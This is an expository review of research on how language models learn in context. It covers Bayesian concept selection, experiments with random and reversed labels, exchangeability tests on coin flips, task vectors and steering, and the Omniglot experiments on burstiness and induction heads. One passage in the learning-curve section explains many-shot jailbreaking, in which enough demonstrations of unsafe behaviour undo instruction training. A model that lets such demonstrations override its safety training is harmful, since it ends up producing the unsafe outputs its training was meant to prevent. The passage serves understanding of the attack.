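Concept selection explains this pattern. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", is almost certainly about sentiment, even if half the labels are wrong. The reviews, the label words and the layout are all evidence for that concept, and shuffling the labels doesn't change them.

Labels still matter under the theory. Suppose 90% of labels are right under the ordinary sentiment concept, and a rival concept assigns "positive" and "negative" by coin toss. One right and one wrong label have a joint probability of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 under the sentiment concept and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under the rival, so each such pair multiplies the rival's odds by about 2.8. Sixteen demonstrations with eight wrong labels multiply them by about 3,500. If the initial odds against the rival were a million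 to one, the sentiment concept would still be far more likely after those 16 demonstrations. After 32 demonstrations with half the labels wrong, the odds would favor the rival by about 13 to 1.

Reversed labels should have a much larger effect. Each one is nine times as probable under a "reversed sentiment" concept as under the ordinary one, so 16 of them shift the odds by a factor of 9¹⁶, or nearly 2 × 10¹⁵. A Bayesian predictor could ignore that evidence only if it gave reversed sentiment almost no prior probability. So the damage from random labels should grow with the number of demonstrations, and the model should eventually follow reversed labels if it has any concept that fits them.

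### Evidence that labels matter

Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, objected that averages hide large differences between tasks. For each of 17 classification datasets, they fitted a straight line to the model's accuracy:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × (percentage of correct labels)

The overall slope β₁ was as high as 0.309, so accuracy fell by about 0.3 points for each percentage point of wrong labels. For a hate speech dataset, the slope was 0.815. Where the slope was below 0.1, the model usually performed poorly even when all the labels were correct. Wrong labels can't lower a score much if it is already close to guessing, so some of the small losses that Min and colleagues averaged may come from tasks the models couldn't do.

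Accuracy can also hide the harm random labels do, because a model whose confidence in the right answer falls from 95% to 60% still gets the answer right. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) therefore measured the probability that Llama and Falcon models gave to the correct label on nine tasks. Random labels lowered this probability in nearly every case where correct demonstrations had brought the model above guessing. The largest Llama 2 model did worse with random labels on all nine tasks.

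The damage grew with the length of the prompt, as the calculation above would suggest. Min and colleagues had seen no such growth when they varied the number of demonstrations, but they used two small models for that test and didn't look at probabilities.

Kossen and colleagues also built a task that no model could have seen in pretraining. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models who wrote each one. All but one of the models they tested did better than chance. A model may know in general what identifying an author involves, but it could only have learned how these two people write from the labelled messages in the prompt.

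### Reversed labels

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, reversed the labels in the demonstrations and scored the answers against the true labels. In a two-label task, a model that follows the reversal perfectly scores 0%, and one that ignores it keeps its usual score. With 16 demonstrations per label, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models' scores hardly changed, and GPT-3's fell only to about chance, so it stopped using the labels' ordinary meaning without adopting the reversed one.

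"Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently" concluded that models gain the ability to override what they learned in pretraining as they get larger. The best evidence is from PaLM, whose three versions differ only in size. Results from text-davinci-002 are weaker evidence because OpenAI had not published its size. The effect of instruction training is less clear. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-trained version of PaLM, never scored below chance against the correct labels, as it would have if it had consistently followed the reversed ones. But text-davinci-002, which also comes from an instruction-trained family, followed the reversed labels best.

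In a second experiment, Wei and colleagues replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so the label words gave no hint of the task. Small models lost much more accuracy than large ones. On one test of whether one sentence follows from another, the PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights scored no better than chance, and only the one with 540 billion did well.

Kossen and colleagues agree that models can follow reversed labels, but found that they don't do so completely. The models beat chance on the reversed task but were less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap levelled off instead of closing as the prompt filled with demonstrations. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped at first but later made no difference. With arbitrary labels such as A and B, the models learned either assignment equally easily. Kossen and colleagues concluded that demonstrations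 can't remove the effect of preferences from pretraining.

This is a problem for the idea that models select concepts exactly as Bayes' rule requires. If each demonstration favoured the reversed concept by 9 to 1, any doubt would disappear quickly. Either the models extract much less evidence from a demonstration than an ideal predictor would, or they are doing something other than Bayesian concept selection.

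These models are several generations old, and newer tests have given mixed results. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot learn a reversed mapping. About half their predictions matched the reversed labels (51.6% on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another), roughly what guessing would give. The paper's more striking result, that no prediction matched both the true label and the reversed one, is true by definition because the two labels always differ.

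*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found the opposite on tasks that depend on understanding a given text. Every model it tested learned the reversed labels, including some with 1.2 to 1.4 billion weights and some that replace attention with a running memory. Models with attention gained the most from extra demonstrations. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (November 2026) still described it as unclear what models learn from labelled examples.

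### Recognising a task or learning a mapping

Much of the disagreement goes away if demonstrations can help in two ways, as in the earlier split between skill recognition and skill learning. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, call the two task recognition and task learning. In task recognition, it doesn't matter which label goes with which input:

p(answer | test input, labelled pairs) = p(answer | test input, inputs, labels)

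In task learning, the model picks up a new mapping from the input-label pairs in the prompt. To separate this from task recognition, one study used 16 classification datasets and models from the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families, with 350 million to 175 billion weights.

| Labels in the demonstrations | What the model can use | Effect of larger models and more demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Recognition and learning | Accuracy rises |
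| Random | Recognition only | Accuracy stays roughly flat |
| Abstract, such as 0 and 1 | Learning only | Accuracy rises steeply |

In the tests with abstract labels, each prompt used a new assignment of symbols and left out all wording that described the task. Even the smallest models showed recognition. With eight randomly labelled demonstrations, a GPT-3 model with 350 million weights scored about 10 points above chance. Learning required larger models. With 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models performed as well with numbers for labels as with the real labels. Improvement was slower on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

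These results explain why Min and colleagues, who used mostly small models and 16 demonstrations, saw so little effect from random labels. The two abilities may also compete during pretraining. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found such competition in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, and stronger competition was correlated with worse in-context learning.

Task recognition fits the theory of Xie and colleagues, and task learning doesn't clearly refute it. The web contains answer keys, coded surveys and other pages that use arbitrary symbols for categories. A model could therefore have a general concept such as "mark each item with one of two symbols according to some property", and use the demonstrations to fill in the property and the symbols. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call learning might be an advanced form of recognition. *Beyond the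 Black Box* (2024) goes further and treats adapting to reversed labels as ordinary Bayesian updating.

If researchers can add a new concept whenever a model does something unexpected, as this reply allows, concept selection can explain any result and makes no predictions. To test the theory, they need an independent account of which concepts pretraining provides, and they can't get one from label experiments on commercial models.

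### What "Bayesian" could mean

When researchers say that in-context learning is Bayesian, they may be making any of these claims:

- The ideal predictor of the pretraining text is Bayesian. This is a mathematical result about mixtures, and no experiment on a trained model can refute it.
- The outputs of a trained model are close to those of the ideal predictor. Label experiments bear on this, but only loosely, since nobody knows the right priors for web text.
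- The model represents a posterior internally and uses it to produce its answers. Testing this means looking inside the network, because very different computations can give the same outputs.

Coin flips allow a stricter test of the outputs than label experiments do, because the Bayesian answer is known.

### Coin flips and the martingale property

A sequence is exchangeable if its probability doesn't depend on the order of its items. For every reordering σ,

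p(z₁, …, zₙ) = p(z_σ(1), …, z_σ(n))

In the earlier example of two equally likely coins, one with a 90% chance of heads and the other with a 10% chance, the sequences HHT, HTH and THH each have probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 4.5%.

A theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti connects this to Bayes' rule. If an endless sequence is exchangeable, its probabilities must have the form

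p(z₁, …, zₙ) = ∫ p(z₁ | θ) × … × p(zₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ

This is a Bayesian model with a hidden variable θ, here the coin's bias, and a prior π. So a predictor of coin flips is exchangeable exactly when it behaves as if it were inferring a hidden bias. As *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) points out, the theorem applies to a transformer only if its own predictions are exchangeable, and the architecture does not guarantee that.

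Checking every reordering is impractical, so Falck and colleagues use the martingale property, which follows from exchangeability:

p(zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ)

The prediction for the next flip must equal the prediction for any later flip. After one head, the chance of another is 82%. Suppose the predictor makes up a second flip before predicting the third. It makes up heads 82% of the time, which raises its predicted chance of heads to 89%, and tails 18% of the time, which lowers it to 50%. The average is 0.82 × 0.89 + 0.18 × 0.50 = 82%, the same as before.

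Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 flips of a coin with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads, and had them continue the sequence many times. With continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within the range the researchers had calculated for a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100 flips, more models fell outside that range. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, even when the continuation was half as long as the data. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on invented patient records that paired a symptom with a disease.

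The failures on long continuations are the weakest part of this evidence because, as Falck and colleagues note, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going off track at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. Accumulated error is a less plausible explanation for the failures on short continuations. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closest to Bayesian behaviour on coin flips. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction training may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse, and Xie and colleagues' theory covers only pretraining.

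Order also matters in ordinary classification. Kossen and colleagues gave models equal numbers of normal and reversed demonstrations, with either the normal or the reversed ones first. An exchangeable predictor would make the same predictions in both cases, but the models favoured whichever labelling came last. This may be sensible for a predictor of web text, where recent words usually predict what comes next better than earlier ones.

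Later work supports the Bayesian view more. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a poor prior for a coin's bias but then update it broadly as Bayes' rule requires. The flips in the prompt also outweighed an explicit statement of the bias. This is consistent with the findings of Falck and colleagues, since a model can respond well to flips it is given and still drift when it continues from flips it generated itself.

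*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) proposes a compromise. A model that violates exchangeability is not exactly Bayesian, but it may be close, so the useful question is how large the gap is. If each prediction has a small KL divergence from the Bayesian one, the model's total loss over a sequence can stay close to the Bayesian total even though the order of the items affects its answers.

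*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the test beyond lists of data to a model that states a belief, reasons about it and then states its belief again. If the model is Bayesian, its initial belief alone should not predict the direction of the change. A model that tends to become surer of whatever it already believed fails this test.

### The shape of the learning curve

Arora and colleagues fitted a Bayesian formula for learning curves first to models trained on GINC, then to seven instruction-trained Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion weights. The tasks for the Gemma and Llama models included reasoning questions, personality questionnaires and harmful requests. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula, 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The quality of the fit is therefore not specific evidence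 for Bayesian updating. The formula also makes the simplifying assumption that all the demonstrations are identical.

The Bayesian scaling law has the advantage of interpretable parameters, such as the prior probability of a behaviour. Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction training and found that the training lowered the prior probability of unsafe behaviour. Enough demonstrations of that behaviour still brought it back, an attack called many-shot jailbreaking. Bayes' rule explains why this is so hard to prevent. If each demonstration multiplies the odds of a behaviour by 4, five more demonstrations can undo training that divides those odds by 1,000, because 4⁵ is 1,024.

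Their experiments on GINC suggest that this depends on the training method. A small amount of continued next-token training on one favoured concept mainly changed the priors. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts also changed what the model had learned about each concept, including the favoured one.

### Concepts inside the network

In *Emergence of Abstractions*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts in the vectors a model computes between input and output. They used six grammar tasks, such as finding the first noun in a sentence, and six tasks that combine two binary numbers with a hidden operation such as AND or XOR. Within each group the inputs looked alike, so a model could identify the task only from how the outputs related to the inputs. They also included a control task with random answers.

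With one demonstration, the vectors for different tasks were mixed together in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and overlapped with those for random answers. By ten demonstrations, many had separated into clusters, one per task. Han and colleagues measured this separation by guessing each vector's task from its ten nearest neighbours. The model was generally more accurate on tasks that were easier to identify this way. AND and OR separated well, while XOR and XNOR still overlapped with the random answers. Han and colleagues think this is because AND and OR are more common in pretraining text, though they didn't check the text.

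This correlation could arise even if the clusters had no effect on performance, so they also tested the effect of changing a layer's output. Replacing it with its average for the correct task raised accuracy on the grammar tasks by about 14%, and replacing it with its average for the control task lowered accuracy by about 15%. The effects on binary arithmetic were smaller, about 2% and 6%. They then trained either the first ten or the last ten layers on the tasks. Training the first ten made the clusters clearer and gave better results than training the last ten, by about 37% in grammar and 24% in arithmetic. This suggests that the early and middle layers identify the task and later layers carry it out.

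These experiments show that the model represents which task it is doing and that its answers depend on this representation. They do not show that it represents a posterior, which would have to assign a probability to each possible task and update those probabilities by the right amount with each demonstration. It is also uncertain how the task vectors form. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that they are weighted sums of the demonstrations, which would not require calculating probabilities explicitly.

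Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, come closer to testing for a posterior. Activation steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activity to push it towards some behaviour. They propose that steering changes the prior and demonstrations add evidence, so that the two should add up in the logarithm of the odds:

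log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)

Here m is the strength of the steering, N is the number of demonstrations, and b is the log odds without steering or demonstrations. The constants a and γ scale the effects of steering and demonstrations, respectively. Suppose b is −8, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. Without steering, the model switches to the new behaviour when √N reaches 8, which takes 64 demonstrations. Steering that adds 4 to the log odds reduces the number of demonstrations needed to 16.

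The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, with up to 128 demonstrations of how someone with a particular personality, such as a narcissist, would answer yes-or-no questions. For steering strengths left out of the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The formula also predicted how many demonstrations the model would need to switch. A similar pattern appeared when the model had to learn scrambled sentiment labels. These predictions are better evidence than a learning curve alone, because many formulas produce an S-shaped curve but few predict how changing the model's internal activity will move it.

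Steering worked only at moderate strengths and in one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini. The formula also describes averages over many prompts better than individual responses. The exponent α is a more basic difficulty. If demonstrations are independent and equally informative, Bayes' rule makes the log odds grow in proportion to N, so α should be zero. Bigelow and colleagues added α because each extra demonstration helps real models less than the one before, and they estimate it from the data. Their results support the idea that prompts and steering act on a shared quantity that behaves like log odds, although it grows more slowly than Bayes' rule predicts.

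## Clustered and rare items: the Omniglot experiments

Nobody knows which concepts web text contains, so some researchers train small networks from scratch on data whose statistics they control. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, did this with pictures of handwritten characters. They suspected that burstiness and a long tail of rare words make language models learn from context, so they built both features into an image-labelling task and varied them.

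In ordinary supervised training, every class appears regularly with the same label, so the network can gradually store the labels in its weights. In meta-training, researchers reassign the labels in every sequence, so the network has to read them from the context. Chan and colleagues point out that text lies between the two, because words mostly keep their meanings but rare words come in bursts that resemble meta-training sequences.

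### The task and the two tests

The images come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. A training sequence has eight image-label pairs and then a ninth image, the query, whose label the network must predict. The labels are whole numbers, and each character keeps its number throughout training.

In a bursty sequence, the query's character appears three times among the eight pairs. A second character also appears three times, so the network can't succeed by repeating the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, the characters are drawn at random from 1,600, so the chance that one of the eight pairs shows the query's character is about 0.5%.

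Suppose a character always has the label 417. In a bursty sequence, a network can get the label from its weights, or it can find a matching image in the context and copy the label that follows it. Both methods give 417, so the network can answer correctly with either one. In a non-bursty sequence, it can only use its weights.

After training, two tests separate these methods:

- **In-context learning.** The context shows two characters that were not in the training data, with four examples of each, and the query is one of the two. One character gets the label 0 and the other gets 1, at random for each sequence. The weights can't contain this assignment, so accuracy above 50% must come from the context. The score compares only the probabilities of 0 and 1, so picking a label from the context at random gives no advantage.
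- **In-weights learning.** All nine images show different characters from training, with their usual labels. The query's label doesn't appear in the context, so the network must have stored it. A guess is right about once in 1,600 tries.

The first test is somewhat harder because the labels 0 and 1 were assigned to other characters during training, and the network has to override those associations.

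### What each change to the data did

Chan and colleagues trained transformers with 12 layers and about 830,000 weights, changing one property of the data at a time.

| Change to the training data | In-context learning | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|
| A larger share of bursty sequences | Rises | Falls |
| More characters (100, then 1,600, then 12,800) | Rises | Falls |
| Several possible labels per character | Rises | Not reported |
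| More variation between images of a character | Tends to rise | Falls |

The first result is the easiest to explain. A network that can copy labels from the context already has a low loss on bursty sequences, so training on them does little to make it memorize. As the share of bursty sequences grows, less of the training encourages memorization.

In the other experiments, 90% of the sequences were bursty. Increasing the number of characters makes each one rarer: a character is the query once in 100 sequences when there are 100 characters, but once in 12,800 when there are 12,800. This makes memorization harder, because each character needs separate practice, but it doesn't make it harder to look up a match in the context. Networks trained on 1,600 characters also memorized more slowly than those trained on fewer, even when compared at the same number of exposures per character, so rarity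 doesn't fully explain the difference. In-context learning needed both burstiness and a large number of characters.

Chan and colleagues rotated and mirrored the original characters to get 12,800. Some characters look the same after a rotation or reflection, so the same shape could have more than one label. As they acknowledge, this may have contributed to the gain, because giving characters several labels has a similar effect.

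In a direct test of the effect of ambiguity, each Omniglot character had several possible labels, and one was chosen at random for each sequence. The label stayed the same within a sequence, much as an ambiguous word usually keeps one meaning throughout a passage. The model could use its weights to narrow the answer to a few labels, but it needed the context to determine which one applied.

The experiments varied the drawings of each character, from a single unchanging image to all 20 drawings. More variation made both matching and memorization harder, but the researchers were surprised to find that it hurt memorization more. This has a limit, since the network must still recognize two different drawings as the same character.

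*Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (Chan et al.) analyses the competition using a simplified model with a weight-based predictor, a context-based predictor, and a gate that chooses between them. By comparing the two predictors' errors, it identifies conditions in which each kind of learning appears. A full transformer trained on the same simplified data gave matching results.

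### A skewed distribution allows both

Language models can learn from a prompt and also remember many facts, but the networks described so far did only one of these well at a time. In those experiments, every character was equally common. Chan and colleagues then made the frequencies Zipfian, using 12,800 characters and various exponents. With an exponent of 0, which keeps all characters equally common, the network learned only from context. As the exponent rose, it memorized more of the common characters and got worse at using the context. At an exponent of 1, it did well at both memorizing common characters and learning from context.

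The character frequencies explain why a moderate skew can help. At an exponent of 1, the character of rank r has a frequency proportional to 1/r. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12,800 is about 10.03, and its first ten terms add up to 2.93. The ten most common characters therefore take about 29% of draws, compared with 0.08% under a uniform distribution, which gives the model plenty of practice at memorizing them. About 90% of the characters are rarer than they would be under a uniform distribution, but together they still account for 23% of draws, and on those draws the model still benefits from using context. At an exponent of 3, the three most common characters take 97% of draws, leaving about 3% for all the others.

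Linguists also find an exponent of roughly 1 for word frequencies. But Chan and colleagues warn that the best exponent may depend on how the network is trained. It probably also depends on the number of classes, since with a million classes and the same exponent, the ten most common would account for only 20% of draws.

The coexistence is limited in other ways too. Good in-weights learning here means that the network had memorized the ten most common characters. On the remaining 12,790, it scored at chance for every exponent. That test could miss some learning, because if it samples those characters evenly, memorizing another 90 would add only 0.7 percentage points. The in-context result also depends partly on the forced choice between 0 and 1. When the network could choose any label, it chose one from the context less often, and its accuracy fell, though it stayed well above chance. This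 matters for the comparison with language models because an ordinary prompt doesn't restrict the answer to two options.

### Does it have to be a transformer?

Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks. They trained 30 of each, half with 2 layers and half with 12, at various learning rates. None scored above chance on the in-context test. They were also no better than the transformers at memorizing, so a preference for memorization can't fully explain their failure. Yet in Xie and colleagues' GINC experiments, an LSTM reached 95.8% accuracy with a vocabulary of 50, higher than any transformer they tried.

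GINC and the Omniglot task make different demands on memory. GINC has five concepts, so a network can summarize the evidence about them in four numbers (the fifth probability follows from the others) and update those numbers as it reads. The fixed-size running memory of a recurrent network suits this. In the Omniglot task, the relevant image-label pair depends on a query that arrives after the pairs, so the network must keep up to eight images and their labels separate, then retrieve one label by comparing images. A transformer can use attention to look back at the earlier images directly, but a recurrent network must have stored them all. A network can also use memorization on Omniglot sequences, whereas it can only infer a GINC document's concept from the context.

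Later work suggests that recurrent networks can do the Omniglot task but rarely learn to. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is attention required for ICL?*, compared 13 architectures, including transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models, which also keep a running memory but train faster. One of their tasks was pure look-up, with nothing to memorize: given "a, 1, b, 3, c, 2, b", the answer is 3. Every architecture learned an easy version. On the hardest version, with 31 pairs, the transformers and several newer designs outperformed the older recurrent networks.

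Lee and colleagues tested three types of recurrent network on Omniglot, and all three learned from context in their best runs, which contradicts Chan and colleagues. But the networks failed on average, and Lee and colleagues attribute the successes to lucky training settings. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because if one training run in 50 succeeds, 30 runs will all fail more than half the time.

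| Share of bursty sequences | What Lee and colleagues found, averaged over runs |
|---|---|
| 0% | No architecture learned from context |
| 50% | Llama 2's design and Hyena strongly favoured context |
| 90% | GPT-2's design, Mamba, H3 and RWKV also learned from context consistently |
| 100% | Recurrent and convolutional networks, RetNet and S4 still favoured memorization |

Hyena, Mamba, H3 and RWKV are alternatives to the transformer, so standard attention isn't necessary for learning from context. The two transformers also differed from each other at 50%, which Lee and colleagues think may be due to how they encode each token's position. Architecture seems to affect how readily a network learns from context rather than whether it can.

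On some tasks, a state-space model even does better than a transformer. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025) trained networks on random Markov chains, sequences in which the probabilities for each token depend on recent tokens. These probabilities change from one sequence to the next. A good predictor counts what has followed the current token so far and adds a small constant to each count, so that nothing gets a probability of zero. If the token has preceded "a" three times and "b" once, adding 1 to each count gives "a" a probability of 4/6. A one-layer Mamba model learned this rule, but a one-layer transformer did not. The paper attributes Mamba's success largely to convolution, an operation that combines neighbouring tokens.

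### From images to text

The Omniglot experiments show that clustered and rare items can cause in-context learning in a small network. Whether they cause it in language models is less certain, because the experiments' training data differ from text in several ways.

The most important difference is that every Omniglot training sequence is already laid out as a few-shot prompt, with eight demonstrations and a query. The test uses the same layout and changes only the characters and labels. The experiments therefore don't explain how a model trained on ordinary documents handles the distribution mismatch.

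The burstiness is also artificial. In usually 90% of sequences, three of the eight pairs show the query's character, and its label always follows it. In text, once "theory" has appeared, the chance of seeing it again declines gradually over thousands of words, and the word after it may be "of", "that" or "predicts". A second appearance of "theory" is therefore much less useful for predicting the next word than a repeated character is for predicting its label.

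Finally, the network receives a training signal only on the last label, while a language model has to predict every token. Most of those predictions depend on grammar and general knowledge, and the language model has to develop a look-up skill alongside everything else it learns. Chan and colleagues list next-token prediction and symbolic inputs as directions for future work.

Lee and colleagues found some indirect evidence that the image task is relevant to language. They trained the same architectures on children's stories with ordinary next-token prediction, then measured how much better each one predicted later tokens than earlier ones. The architectures that had done well on Omniglot generally improved most over a story. This suggests that the two tasks draw on similar abilities, but it doesn't show that burstiness in the stories produced those abilities.

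Chan and colleagues also see their results as evidence against the idea that models only draw on examples from training, since the test characters were new. Their argument holds for the characters, but most of the training sequences had trained the network to find a match and copy its label. In the terms used earlier, the network used a skill from training to learn a new mapping from the prompt.

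### Exact copies

Burstiness and rarity were not enough to produce in-context learning on other images. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) found that bursty sequences produced none on three collections of more complex images, CIFAR-100 (objects), Caltech-101 (objects) and DTD (textures). In-context learning appeared when the researchers pasted the query image itself into the context three times, instead of using three other images of the same class.

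They explain this by dividing the look-up into two steps. First, an attention head attaches each image to the label after it. Then another head compares the query with the earlier images and retrieves the matching label. Neither step lowers the loss without the other, so gradient descent does little to develop either one. When the context contains the query image itself, the comparison is almost trivial, so the network can start by learning the first step. In a small three-layer network, the head for the first step formed only when the training data included exact copies of the query image.

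On Omniglot, a single copy of the query in the context was enough, and Bratulić and colleagues concluded in 2025 that burstiness is not essential. In the journal version, *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Across Modalities*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2026) concluded instead that *high* burstiness is not essential. The narrower claim is more accurate because a context that contains a copy of the query still has a recurring item.

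Exact copying and burstiness are hard to separate in text because each occurrence of a token enters a language model as the same vector, apart from information about its position, whereas two drawings of the same character differ. Bratulić and colleagues also counted repeated phrases in Wikipedia and two collections of web text, and found that even 20-token phrases recur within a window of 2,048 tokens. For example, one Wikipedia list of centaurs repeatedly describes them fighting "against the Lapiths at Pirithous' wedding". The team's results therefore help explain why the recipe is less reliable for images, and they fit the view that burstiness matters in text.

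Bratulić and colleagues' results are compatible with the finding that variation within a class helps. In Chan and colleagues' experiment with no variation, each character had only one image in the whole training set, which made memorization very easy. Bratulić and colleagues repeated an image within a sequence but kept many different images of each class in the training set, so matching became easier while memorization stayed hard.

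Bratulić and colleagues reinterpret the effect of rare classes in the same way. With bursty sequences but no exact copies, networks trained on 200 to 600 Omniglot characters learned little or nothing from context. They did learn from context when the researchers randomly changed the query's label in 20% of sequences. In bursty sequences, the change applied to every appearance of the character, so the context still gave the right label when the memorized one was wrong. In-context learning never appeared when the researchers used a pretrained image encoder, because it made memorization easy. On this view, rarity helps because it makes memorized labels a poor substitute for the context, and other obstacles to memorization can have the same effect.

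Training on 3,598 images with a skewed (Zipfian) distribution over 463 characters gave better in-context learning than training on 3,600 images spread evenly over 200. The skewed set had more than twice as many characters, so this comparison can't separate the effect of skew from that of variety. Adding exact copies to the even set helped more than using the skewed set did.

The recipe with copies also worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, whether the training set had 15 classes or 950. Its effect was smaller on recordings of brain activity from people imagining movements. That task had three possible answers, so chance was about 33%. Burstiness alone gave accuracies between 33.3% and 33.6% on three new datasets. With exact copies and random label changes, accuracy rose to 37.6%, 39.7% and 47.7%.

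### Contrast within a context

A model also has to determine whether a repeated item is relevant. If all eight pairs showed the query's character, the context would be extremely bursty, but a network could succeed by copying any label without using the images. Chan and colleagues' bursty sequences prevent this because five of the eight pairs show other characters.

In *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They continued training the models on tasks such as translation and writing database queries, with a few worked examples in each context. When the examples were random, the models relied on their weights and lost much of their ability to use the context. When all the examples resembled the query, the models tended to copy. Asked to translate "The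 Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" into Tamil, one of these models returned the translation given in an example about a riot in an Iraqi prison.

The solution was to train on a mix of contexts. Some held random examples, some held examples similar to the query, and some held one similar example among unrelated ones. Some contexts also included close paraphrases of the query. Models trained this way used relevant examples when the context had them and otherwise relied on what they had stored in their weights.

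A simplified transformer shows why the mixture should help. Its answer is a weighted average of an estimate from its weights, which counts as 1, and the labels in the context. Leaving out a term for the plain average of the labels, example i counts as

sᵢ = exp(θ₁ × similarityᵢ + θ₂)

where similarity is near 1 for a close match to the query and near 0 for an unrelated example. θ₂ sets how much the model trusts the context in general, and θ₁ sets how much that trust depends on similarity. Random contexts push θ₂ down until the model ignores every example. Contexts with only similar examples can push θ₂ up until it trusts every example. To do well on both random contexts and contexts with one good match, the model needs a large θ₁ and a negative θ₂. With θ₁ = 20 and θ₂ = −10, for example, a perfect match counts about 22,000 times as much as the stored estimate, and an unrelated example counts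 0.00005 times as much.

Malu and colleagues argue that the need for contrast within a context doesn't follow from burstiness alone, but their experiments support this only weakly. When they left out the paraphrases, their method did no better than a simple mixture of random and similar contexts. They suggest that real examples chosen for similarity already vary in how closely they match the query, which would provide some contrast. Their models could also already learn in context before the experiments began, so the results bear more directly on how to preserve the ability than on how pretraining creates it.

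## When learning from context appears during training and when it fades

The Omniglot experiments show that bursty, varied data favour learning from context, but they don't show how gradient descent builds the ability or whether it lasts. Later work attributes both to the order in which a network learns two ways of reducing its loss, memorizing and using the context. Whichever it learns first leaves less error for the other to remove.

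### A circuit that forms suddenly

Reddy (2024), in *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, made the image task small enough to analyse. He replaced the drawings with vectors of 63 random numbers and used a network with only two attention layers of one head each, followed by a small classifier. Each sequence contained eight item-label pairs and a target to label. The classes shared 32 labels, and each class kept its label throughout training. This network reproduced the main effects Chan and colleagues had found, including the benefit of a Zipf exponent of 1 for both kinds of learning.

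To study timing, Reddy added sequences of new classes, which the network could label only by using the context. Accuracy on these rose in two stages. The network first slowly learned to guess among the eight labels in the context, which raised the chance of a correct answer from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Then accuracy jumped to almost 100%.

The jump coincided with the formation of an induction head, which works here in four steps:

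1. In the first layer, each label attends to the item just before it.
2. The head copies that item into a spare part of the label's vector.
3. In the second layer, the target attends to the label whose copied item matches it.
4. The head passes that label to the classifier.

Reddy then replaced the attention layers with formulas that had just two adjustable numbers, one for the attention in step 1 and one for the matching in step 3. This simplified model made the same jump and responded to changes in the data in the same ways, which is good evidence that the induction head accounts for the full network's behaviour.

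A still simpler model shows why the change is so sudden. Let a be the strength of the attention in step 1, b the strength of the matching in step 3, and c how strongly the classifier responds to the label it receives. With N pairs in the context and L possible labels, the loss is

loss = log[1 + (N − 1)e^(−z) + (L − N)e^(−z′)]

where

z = c(e^y − 1)/(e^y + 2N), z′ = c e^y/(e^y + 2N), y = b e^a/(e^a + N)

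If a, b and c all start at zero, only c has a gradient. Near zero, the gradient on b is proportional to c, and the gradient on a is proportional to b × c, so neither can grow much until c has. With 32 labels and eight pairs, the initial gradient on c is only about 0.04, which explains the slow stage. Once c is large enough, a and b speed up each other's growth and the loss drops sharply.

In this model, c grows at first because guessing among the labels in the context is better than guessing among all of them. Reddy tested this by putting every possible label in every context, which removed this advantage. Only two of six networks then learned to use the context properly. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes a similar intermediate stage in an extended version of the task. The network first ignored the context, then used only the labels in it, and finally used the item-label pairs.

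The form of attention also matters. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed the copying in the first layer and found that it changed abruptly as the amount of training data increased. This abruptness depended on softmax, the operation that turns attention scores into weights adding up to 1. Without it, the attention pattern developed more smoothly.

### How the data change the gradient

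Reddy explains the effects of the data as changes in how fast each method develops. Many varied classes slow memorization, as in the Omniglot experiments, while burstiness speeds up the induction head because each context contains more examples of the target's class. With Zipfian frequencies, the rare classes keep the loss high enough for the induction head to form. Once it forms, little error is left, so memorization almost stops.

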